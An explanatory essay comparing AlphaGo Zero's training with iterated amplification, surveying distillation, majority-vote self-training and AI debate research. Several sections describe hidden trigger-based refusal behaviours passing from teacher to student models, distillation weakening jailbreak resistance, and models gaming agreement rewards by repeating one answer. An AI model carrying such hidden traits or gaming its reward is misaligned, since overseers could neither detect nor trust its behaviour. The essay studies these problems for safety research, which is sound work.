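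Iterated amplification may be especially prone to passing hidden traits from teacher to student. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student acquires an internal direction close to the teacher's, and the effect works mainly when both start from the same model. In Christiano's loop, X learns from a system built out of recent copies of X. The loop also relies on many machine-generated answers, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that hidden traits become easier to detect in students as the amount of such data grows.

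What a student inherits also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it learns from. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words but otherwise behave normally. Students that learned from the teachers' written output refused only about 1% of triggered requests. Students that learned to match the teachers' full list of probabilities for each token, on ordinary instructions, refused 57.5% on average and up to 85.5%. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns from a full list of probabilities, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained X on answers alone. This suggests that X would be less likely than AlphaGo Zero's network to inherit a hidden rule that applies only in rare circumstances.

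The same study reports that a teacher's knowledge of test questions passes to a student through lists of numbers. The evidence is weaker on GPQA, a science test of 198 questions. Mansurov and colleagues also tried a teacher that had not studied the test, but for only one model. With that model, a student that learned from numbers got only about three more questions right when its teacher had studied the test. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the difference was nearly nine percentage points.

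A copy can also lose good habits that its training never exercises. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used only harmless instructions to distill larger models into smaller ones that already refused most harmful requests. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a small Gemma model rose from 16% to 51% when the training data used the usual chat format, and to 19% when it was plain text. Training the same model on reference answers in chat format, with no teacher, weakened its safety just as much, so the cause may be further training of any kind.

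*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes distillation that was meant to strengthen refusals but weakened them. Only 3.1% of attacks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, and the study suggests that the students magnified the teacher's small flaws.

Developers may be able to remove a hidden trait without knowing what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a teacher's trait affects all the data it produces, while the skills needed vary from task to task. They compared the changes that several datasets cause in the student's weights, then isolated and removed the part common to all of them. This suppressed preferences for particular animals with almost no loss of performance. In iterated amplification, however, H's values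 ought to affect every dataset too, so someone would have to examine the common part before deleting it.

Losing things in distillation can even be useful. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. A little further training brought the Korean back. When they instead trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model, it reproduced the desired behaviour but relearned Korean much more slowly. Starting each round of iterated amplification with a fresh network might likewise keep hidden traits from carrying over, and it would remove the shared starting point on which subliminal learning mostly depends. However, every round would then need a full training run. Lee and colleagues reduced the computing required by partly scrambling the old network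 instead of replacing it, but their most robust version still took 60–80% of the computing needed to train from scratch. Extra computing of this sort made Ofer doubt that safe distillation could compete.

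## What the game result does, and what replaces it in iterated amplification

Amplification can correct the errors that distillation introduces only if something reveals them. In Go, much of that evidence comes from the result of the game, which a computer can determine regardless of what the network predicted. Iterated amplification has no such result, and Christiano and colleagues called this lack of an external objective the key difference between their method and expert iteration. How much this difference matters depends on what the result contributes to AlphaGo Zero's training, and on whether a person answering small questions can contribute the same.

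### Where the result enters

The game result matters most as z, the training target for the value estimate. Silver and colleagues also used results to score simulations that reach the end of a game, to decide whether a new network should replace the best one, and to check for mistaken resignations.

The game result z affects the policy target only indirectly. The network's move probabilities p learn from the search, the search relies on the value estimate v, and v learns from z. If v stops learning from z, the loop has no other source of information about which moves help the program win.

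Game results are informative even at the start of training, when the moves are close to random. When few moves remain, the side with far more territory will usually win however badly both players finish, so v can learn from random games which late positions are good. The search can then steer towards those positions from a few moves earlier, and v learns about still earlier positions from the better games that result. A result can mislead, as it did in the Connect Four experiment, but such errors should become rarer as play improves.

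### A Go program without results

Suppose DeepMind had trained v to match the search's own estimate of each position, meaning the average value of all its simulations, and had the search use the network's estimate for finished games instead of scoring them, but kept the rest of the loop. Suppose also that the network gives v = 0 for every position, rating every game as even.

Every simulation then returns 0, so every Q is 0 and the search chooses moves by the exploration bonus U alone. U is always largest for the move with the fewest visits relative to its prior probability (the highest P / (1 + N)), so the visits stay in proportion to the priors. In the three-move position from earlier, 1,600 simulations would give A, B and C about 960, 480 and 160 visits.

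| Move | Network's probability p | Search probability in the earlier example | Search probability with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The search returns the network's own probabilities and an average value of 0, which v already predicts. Neither the policy part nor the value part of the loss changes the network, so the program could play millions of games without learning anything about Go.

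Some details of AlphaGo Zero's training would still change the network, but they wouldn't improve it. The random noise that DeepMind mixes into the priors would push the policy towards giving every move equal probability. With a temperature near zero, the search would put all its probability on the move the network already rated highest, and training on that target would turn a random preference into a fixed one.

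Besides zero, another empty solution is to rate every position as a certain win for Black. The search would return the same ratings, because every line of play it examined would end in a position that the network rates as a win for Black. The true values would also come back unchanged, so agreement between the network and the search doesn't establish which values are right.

Because every game ends, the exact scores of finished games determine the value of every position for any given way of playing. The scores determine the values of positions one move from the end, which in turn determine those two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board.

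*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021), by DeepMind researchers including David Silver of the AlphaGo Zero team, describes the same danger in a related setting. The researchers took agents that learn a model of their environment and added a training objective that pushes the model and the value estimates to agree. They warned that the most obvious version of this objective could let an agent settle on zero rewards and zero values everywhere, so they kept training on real experience as well. In small, randomly generated problems, the obvious version didn't help, and a second version did harm. A third, which held the model's prediction fixed as a target for the value estimate, made learning faster. Training for agreement can evidently help, but only alongside real outcomes.

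### Yudkowsky's recurrent network

Yudkowsky made a more general form of this objection in his 2018 critique. He described tree search as an algorithm whose intermediate results can feed further rounds of the same algorithm. A network that copies those results skips part of the computation, so the next search behaves somewhat like a longer and wider one. But in his view, the system's alignment comes from the "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the search.

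He then imagined a system with no such function. A recurrent neural network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can run for any number of steps. Suppose one plays Go, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Naive amplification trains a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps. It then runs the first network for another 200 steps from that state and trains the second to jump to the new state. One might naively expect the result to keep trying to win at Go, since the original network was.

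Yudkowsky stipulated that the original network can't keep improving forever. If it settles on a move after 500 steps and never changes it, the amplifier will reach that move faster but never get beyond it, because nothing in the set-up measures whether one move is better than another. If the network's choice kept wandering, the amplifier would copy the wandering. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the system being amplified could become very smart by running for long enough.

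Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even those with only a short time to think, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces.

The two therefore disagree about people, though they agree about the logic. Whether Christiano is right probably depends on the question. Extra time should bring someone checking a mathematical proof closer to the truth, because they can work through it a second way and catch a mistake. But someone forecasting how many people will ride a tram in twenty years may only become more confident in a guess.

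Christiano's position is strongest on questions of value, such as how much a city should care about costs to its residents in thirty years. It isn't obvious what a right answer could be other than the one careful people would reach after enough thought. Christiano and colleagues make a related point about the transit system. If designers had an external measure of quality, they could have an AI search for whatever scored best on it. Without one, they can define the task by how the human splits up the question. That is reasonable for the city's priorities, but the number of future passengers doesn't depend on how anybody splits the question.

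### Steiner's objection and the smallest questions

In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner also raised iterated amplification's lack of a game result. Steiner argued that tree search works because the program can evaluate future positions, and because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps p grounded in reality. The network can even stand in for the environment, since it also picks the opponent's moves. Steiner thought iterated amplification seemed to be a search for answers that the model would repeat if it consulted itself again, with no guarantee that such answers existed or were any good.

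Christiano replied to this objection that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded. He added that it is more likely to be stable, and that this had partly motivated the 2018 experiments. Steiner then withdrew part of the objection after realising that the "tree" in iterated amplification was a tree of subquestions, which made the analogy with search much closer.

Another commenter suggested that iterated amplification is also grounded, because at some point the person has no model to consult. At the bottom of the tree, H answers the smallest questions unaided. OpenAI lists this among the method's assumptions. In the 2018 experiments, the lookups, which always returned correct answers, served the same purpose. If every subquestion is smaller than its parent, correct answers at the bottom can determine the answers above them, much as final scores determine the values of earlier positions.

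Steiner agreed that this holds for the training data but saw a remaining difference in the simulated games. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move badly or at random, and the model in iterated amplification has no equivalent signal. Early on, AlphaGo Zero's simulations don't reach the end of the game, but Steiner's point applies equally to its finished self-play games.

There are two reasons to think the difference matters. First, a game of Go always ends, even between random players, whereas a tree of questions reaches the bottom only if H splits questions well. Second, the result of a game is also a test of all the moves that led to it. When H correctly answers a small question, such as what a comparable tram line cost to build, the answer doesn't show whether H asked the right questions or combined the replies sensibly. Mistakes in those steps can spread up the tree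 without anyone noticing.

### How errors build up

Christiano had recognised this problem in October 2016, a year before AlphaGo Zero. He warned that combining many decisions naively makes the whole less reliable than its parts. Over several rounds of amplification, a tiny chance of failure could grow to near certainty.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that X answers the smallest questions correctly 99% of the time. Each question at the next level needs two correct subanswers and one step that combines them, and the combining step goes right 99% of the time. X then learns from the results and keeps 99% of the right answers. If aₙ is X's accuracy at level n, then

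aₙ₊₁ = 0.99 × 0.99 × aₙ²

Accuracy falls to 96% at the first level, 80% at the third and 15% at the sixth. The decline speeds up because the number of steps that must all go right roughly doubles with each level. At the sixth level, a correct answer depends on 190 steps: 64 answers to the smallest questions, 63 combining steps and 63 copying steps. 0.99¹⁹⁰ is about 0.15.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nobody checks anything, and that a single wrong subanswer always spoils the final answer. The last assumption is too strict for many real questions, since a small error in one cost estimate would rarely change which transit design is better. The outcome also depends heavily on the starting figures. If all three rates were 99.9%, X would still be right 83% of the time at the sixth level.

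AlphaGo Zero is less exposed to this problem because it learns directly from game results at every level. It learns to evaluate opening positions from the outcomes of whole games, not only from its estimates of middle-game positions.

Majority voting can correct many of the errors. Suppose H asks three copies of X each subquestion and takes the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is right with probability a, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3a² − 2a³, even if wrong copies always give the same answer. For copies that are right 99% of the time, this gives 99.97%. The combining and copying steps still lose about 2% at every level, but the next vote removes most of that loss before it can spread.

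The repair is much weaker if the copies make the same mistakes. In the middle column below, half of X's errors are shared by all three copies, and the rest are independent.

| Level | No voting | Three votes, half of errors shared | Three votes, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest questions | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| 4 | 63% | 90% | 98% |
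| 5 | 39% | 87% | 98% |
| 6 | 15% | 84% | 98% |

Adding more voters wouldn't help much in the middle column, because a vote can't remove an error that every voter makes. Each answer relies on two subanswers, so shared errors double from one level to the next. With these figures, accuracy eventually levels off only if at most about a quarter of X's errors are shared. If the share is larger, accuracy keeps falling, although more slowly than without voting.

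Copies of X are likely to share many errors because they have the same weights. If distillation leaves X with a wrong rule for some kind of question, every copy has that rule. The copies can answer differently only because language models choose their words partly at random, which mostly matters when X is unsure. A reader of Christiano's 2016 proposal noted that it relied on independent results, since nobody can usefully combine three identical agents.

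In Christiano's version of voting, three agents would discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approved of. If one agent was bad, the scheme would still help as long as the other two could recognise good proposals better than chance. He pointed out that ordinary error correction relies on a single right answer that all the sound copies will give, whereas many questions have several acceptable answers. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good, but the agents choose at random and the good agents can't agree on one, there may be no way to push the failure rate below 1%. The transit question has this problem, since three sound copies could easily recommend three different designs.

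### What voting achieves in practice

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab, 2025) shows that voting can produce an error-free solution to a very long task when its conditions hold. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to separate calls of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

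If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival, it wins this kind of vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that is wrong 1% of the time should make its first error after about 100 moves. By this formula, requiring a three-vote lead would give it about a 34% chance of completing all million moves without an error, and a four-vote lead would give it a 99% chance. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong less than 1% of the time, and it completed the whole puzzle without an error using a three-vote lead.

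Shared errors appeared even in this simple task. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model had become confused.

The puzzle was also easier than amplification because every call received the full strategy in its instructions and only had to apply it to the current arrangement of disks. Voting kept the execution of a known plan reliable, but in amplification H would also have to come up with the plan.

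Votes among different models correct more errors than votes among copies. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking the best. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, choosing the model's most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing by majority vote of four models from different developers was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those solutions. Letting Qwen3-235B grade its own solutions was right 30% of the time.

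Liu attributes the difference to how wrong answers are distributed. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so votes for wrong answers are split while votes for the right one add up. But a panel can't catch an error that all its members share. All four models gave the same wrong answer on almost none of the competition problems, but they did so on 3% of the questions in a graduate-level science test and 14.3% in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. On the science test, the panel's advantage over a single model's vote was too small to be statistically reliable.

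Designers of iterated amplification could therefore train several versions of X and let them vote. That would probably help less than Liu's mathematics results suggest, since all the versions would learn from the same H. Even models from separate companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, which is discouraging for a method meant to make its models steadily more accurate.

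### Agreement as a reward

Developers can also use voting to replace the missing result, by rewarding a model whenever its answer matches the majority of its own answers. This is similar to the Go program that trains v on its own search, because the model's own answers set the target.

The outcome can be similar too. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained with this reward improved briefly and then collapsed. They sometimes gave "0" as the final answer even when the reasoning before it was correct, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the same reward, and another based on the model's own confidence, over long training runs. With majority voting, only a small model specialised in mathematics remained stable, and it too collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

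In shorter runs, however, rewarding agreement often recovers most of the benefit of rewarding correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way each training step adds up corrections from a batch of questions. A question's own correction accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. Corrections from wrong majorities push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while corrections from right majorities push it in a common direction.

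Wilson and colleagues measured these corrections in five fairly small models. The combined push from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the push from correct answers, within the margin of error. Randomly mismarking up to 30% of answers did not change the direction. The direction was no longer right when they mismarked the same share by a consistent rule, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. Training on correct answers still produced a better model in the end.

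These findings suggest that the calculation above may be too pessimistic about scattered mistakes, because X could learn the right rule from many answers that contain a few unrelated errors. They give no reason to expect X to avoid H's consistent mistakes. If H always forgets maintenance costs, every answer about transit will push X towards forgetting them too, and more training data won't help.

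The models in these experiments had also learned a great deal before they were rewarded for agreeing with themselves, so their majority answers were often right. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, so training its value estimates to agree with one another would only have reinforced noise. Developers of current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have largely restored an exact signal by training on tasks where answers can be checked with a program, a proof checker or a reference answer.

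## Experiments that ran the loop without a reward

Christiano and his colleagues ran iterated amplification in 2018 partly to test whether a model could learn anything useful from targets that copies of itself had helped produce. Later researchers have tried similar training with human raters instead of a script, and with language models that already know a lot before the loop begins. In every experiment that worked, the model got correct information from some source other than a reward, and that source helps explain how far the training got.

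### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles that a computer can solve directly, so they could check every answer. OpenAI described the solutions as ones "which we pretend we don't know". For each puzzle the model X received a set of facts, such as the links in a network, and answered questions about them. A short program stood in for the human H and split each question into smaller ones.

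| Puzzle, at full size | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering: a rule that rearranges 64 items | Where does an item end up after k applications? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments: 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search: a value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What do the values of all strings matching `0**1*0` add up to? | Fill the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
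| Shortest path: 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find: 64 points in eight separate groups, each with one labelled point | What is the label in x's group? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask the same question about that point | 20,000 |

None of these splits is an efficient way to solve the puzzle by hand. A wildcard pattern of six asterisks matches all 64 strings, so answering a question about it using only the program's splits takes 64 lookups. Once X has learned patterns with five asterisks, the same question takes two calls to X and one addition.

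Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the researchers increased the size whenever X matched at least 85% of its targets. The targets came from the amplified system, so this test measured agreement with that system rather than correctness. The program returned "?" when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive, and X could easily have learned to predict that symbol without learning to solve the puzzle. The researchers therefore left "?" answers out of the 85%.

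They then compared X with a model that learned from the true answers by supervised learning. X mastered all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than the supervised model. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of true answers, while iterated amplification used none and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program. This saves H's labour, but X still trained on a vast number of examples, which H′, the model that imitates H, produced with X's help.

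X trained on each of those examples about ten times before the researchers discarded it, so producing the examples only roughly doubled the computation per question. Most of the computation went into processing the facts, so the researchers asked many questions about each set of facts, which made training about ten times faster.

The loop was also stable. Early trials suggested that averaging X's recent parameters made training steadier, and the averaging did not noticeably slow learning. X was always slightly less accurate than the system it copied, but these losses did not compound as in the previous section's calculation. The amplified system soon reached almost perfect accuracy on the lowest level of the permutation puzzle, which needs only lookups, so the higher levels could build on reliable answers.

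The experiments show that the loop can be stable with no outside reward, which Steiner had doubted. X started from random parameters, so everything it learned about the puzzles came through the loop. But the program, unlike a person, could be relied on to split questions correctly, and its lookups were always accurate. The lookups also caught some of X's mistakes. In the shortest-path puzzle, the program checked whether X's suggested first step was linked to the starting point and rejected it if not. Someone planning a transit system can't look up whether a passenger forecast is right.

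*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment without the program. Models solved problems slightly harder than those they had learned, trained on their own solutions, and repeated the process. Models that began with 10-digit addition progressed to 100-digit addition with no sign of levelling off. In some tasks, filtering the solutions for correct ones made performance on harder problems improve exponentially from round to round. The easy problems at the start supplied the ground truth. Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because a longer sum uses the same rule as a shorter one.

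### Summaries of whole books

In 2021, OpenAI brought people into the process, on a task with no exact answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to summarise novels. Christiano helped manage the team. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a fixed program cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries into new texts for the model to summarise, and this repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

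At every level of this tree, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two model-written ones. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they didn't need to read the book. Without the tree, someone would have had to read the entire book for each label, which the researchers estimated would cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best version of the largest model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. A few human summaries scored no higher, but on average the model's were much worse, and many read like lists of events.

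Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from each level carried through to the top. Training on the whole tree did not help. A model trained only on each book's opening passages and the summary combining them did about as well, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected this was partly because each round of training changed the lower summaries, so the higher levels kept receiving unfamiliar text. In amplification, the inputs also change as the model trains.

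Other mistakes came from how the program divided the work. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Ought's judges misread the film review for the same reason, and better copying would not have prevented either mistake. Mystery novels are harder still, because a detail may matter only in light of something hundreds of pages later.

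The experiment tested only part of iterated amplification. A program chose how to split the books, and human preferences supplied the reward at every level, so the reward was tied to the truth wherever a person could compare a summary with the text it summarized. Wu and colleagues also did not distill the whole task. They trained no model to summarize a book in one step, which would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, so each book had to go through the full tree of summaries.

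### Training on the majority's answer

Work since 2025 comes closer to a loop that supplies its own targets, although the model no longer starts from nothing. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates 64 answers to each question and receives the majority-vote reward described in the previous section. Voting serves as amplification, without decomposition, and rewarding answers that match the vote serves as distillation.

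Zuo and colleagues applied this to the questions of each test in turn, without giving the model the correct answers. The table shows how often a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, was right.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC, an easier competition | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 46.7% | 83.4% |
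| GPQA, graduate-level science | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The gains in mathematics are large. Training on one test also improved scores on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The approach did little for this model in science, where voting can't supply facts the model lacks, though most of the other models gained a few points.

On a single question considered alone, such training can only strengthen the model's existing preference. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and each round of training makes its choices match the majority of three independent attempts. A model that starts out right 60% of the time moves to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%. The two approach fixed points at 100% and 0%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that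 under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer goes to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Yet Zuo and colleagues' models ended up more accurate than the votes they started from, which seems to contradict this argument. They could improve because training on one question also changes a model's answers to others. Wilson and colleagues measured this effect on 134 hard problems that their model did not train on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would have corrected.

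The same experiment shows how much performance a model loses without a reward signal. Wilson and colleagues trained one copy of a model on its own majority answers and another on correct answers, using the same questions, and tested both on MATH-500.

| Gain after 20 steps, in percentage points | Majority answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 |

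Training on the majority answer improved single answers almost as much as training on the correct answers, but it barely improved the vote. Distillation worked well, while the amplified system that supplied the targets hardly got stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the search and the network improved together for forty days. Wilson and colleagues' runs were short and involved one model, and Zuo and colleagues saw larger gains in voting accuracy when they trained on the test questions, so the gap between improvement in single answers and improvement in the vote will vary.

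Longer training can reduce performance. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two sets of mathematics problems, this matched training on correct answers. On a third set, of about 17,000 problems, performance rose at the same rate for 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. When performance fell, the model's reward from its own votes jumped. The model had begun to write strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

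Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training in time. They proposed using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which means relying on some ground truth again. Other researchers try to detect the collapse without labels. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes, to allow intervention before a wrong majority takes over. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), judges that such safeguards help, but that consensus still offers "no independent guarantee of correctness".

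Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by separating chance, where a limited number of answers may produce an unrepresentative majority, from bias, where the model would prefer the wrong answer however many times it tried. Training can allow for chance by treating close votes more cautiously, and their method for doing so matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. Bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. The million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment succeeded because its model already had very little bias.

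The correct information in these experiments comes mostly from earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that had failed to learn from majority votes. The researchers first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions that reached correct answers. After this preparation, the model improved substantially when trained on its own majority answers. The same preparation did not work with only the final solutions and no reasoning.

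In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that rewards based on a model's own signals have limits as training scales up, though they remain useful on small sets of questions. They use the step at which a model collapses as a measure of how much it knew beforehand. They also report early evidence that a different kind of reward, based on tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find, may avoid the limit. Go is such a task, since counting the score is much easier than finding a winning line.

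### Labels that fit together

A majority vote looks at one question at a time. Wen, who had worked on the study of misled human raters, tried a method that compares answers across questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model labels a whole set of claims as true or false, and a search looks for the labels D that score highest on

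U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each claim's label after reading the other labeled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose there are two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on a software test or writing correct code is more harmless. The contradiction rule allows only one claim in each pair to be true. Labeling honesty and correct code as more harmless makes the labels easy to predict from one another, because both follow from one idea. Labeling lying and cheating as more harmless also satisfies the rule, and scores lower only because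 the model already has some idea of what "harmless" means.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, has the model label it given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also often keeps changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. Like AlphaGo Zero, this method uses many calls to a model to produce better training targets than one call would give, but it runs the cycle only once.

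The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on these labels and of the same models trained on external labels.

| Task | Labels from the search | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers that test common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per example) |
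| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People guessed the blog authors' gender correctly only 60% of the time, so on this task the model's own labels were much better than human supervision could have been. Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that people can't supervise well, although in this case the model already had the knowledge and the search only had to bring it out.

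Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from Anthropic's usual human labels. The two scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant met the company's existing standards.

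Without the rule against contradictions, the search on the helpfulness task almost always ended with the same label on every example, which is perfectly predictable but uninformative. By excluding this empty solution, the rule does part of what a game result does, but it can't pick out the right concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" one always mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing about this preference, and its labels were no better than random guesses. A city's view of how much to spend now to benefit residents thirty years from now could be just as hard to recover from general knowledge, so H would have to supply it.

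The benchmarks in these tests may also have been unusually easy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder ones and tested several methods on them, including some that use no labels and others that learn only from easy, labelled examples. One of the methods tested is related to the search but needs less compute, and earlier work had found it to be about as accurate as the search.

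In one test, the text mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. The character's opinion pulled the methods away from the correct solution more strongly than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. In another test, the methods had to sort politicians' statements by factual accuracy, but most sorted them by political leaning. The labels tend to follow whichever feature stands out most to the model.

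A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. The transit question also mixes facts and values, so copies of X trained only for coherence might report a contested political judgement to H as confidently as a construction cost.

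## How the comparison entered debate and other early oversight proposals

AlphaGo Zero faces an opponent that benefits from its mistakes, and the final score exposes some of them, but a model that learns from its own majority answers has no opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding one in *AI safety via debate*. They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better, and published it seven months after Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero.

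In the debate game, two copies of a model receive the same question and each states an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

### A game of Go as an argument

Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice who asks AlphaZero for the best move in a Go position can't tell whether its suggestion is any good, but can ask a second copy for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends. Counting the score takes little skill. AlphaZero's strength gave the researchers confidence that debate could reach superhuman performance.

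The value of the first move depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large for anyone to read. One game follows a single path through it. A novice can learn from that path because each player has looked for the continuation that is worst for the other, so the novice learns less when weak players miss wins, as they did in the Connect Four experiment.

A debate about a transit system would also follow one path. Alice recommends the first design and Bob the second. Bob objects that Alice's forecast counts passengers twice if they change trains. Alice replies that the survey counted people rather than journeys, and quotes the line that shows it. The judge only has to read that line. If Bob had a stronger objection, he should have used it, so losing this point counts against his whole case.

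This reasoning rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to test. If it holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth, and self-play might teach them to. The claim isn't needed in Go because a player can't misreport the score. Go is also unusually convenient because, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out, few problems come in the form of a two-player game with one winner.

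### How much a limited judge could settle

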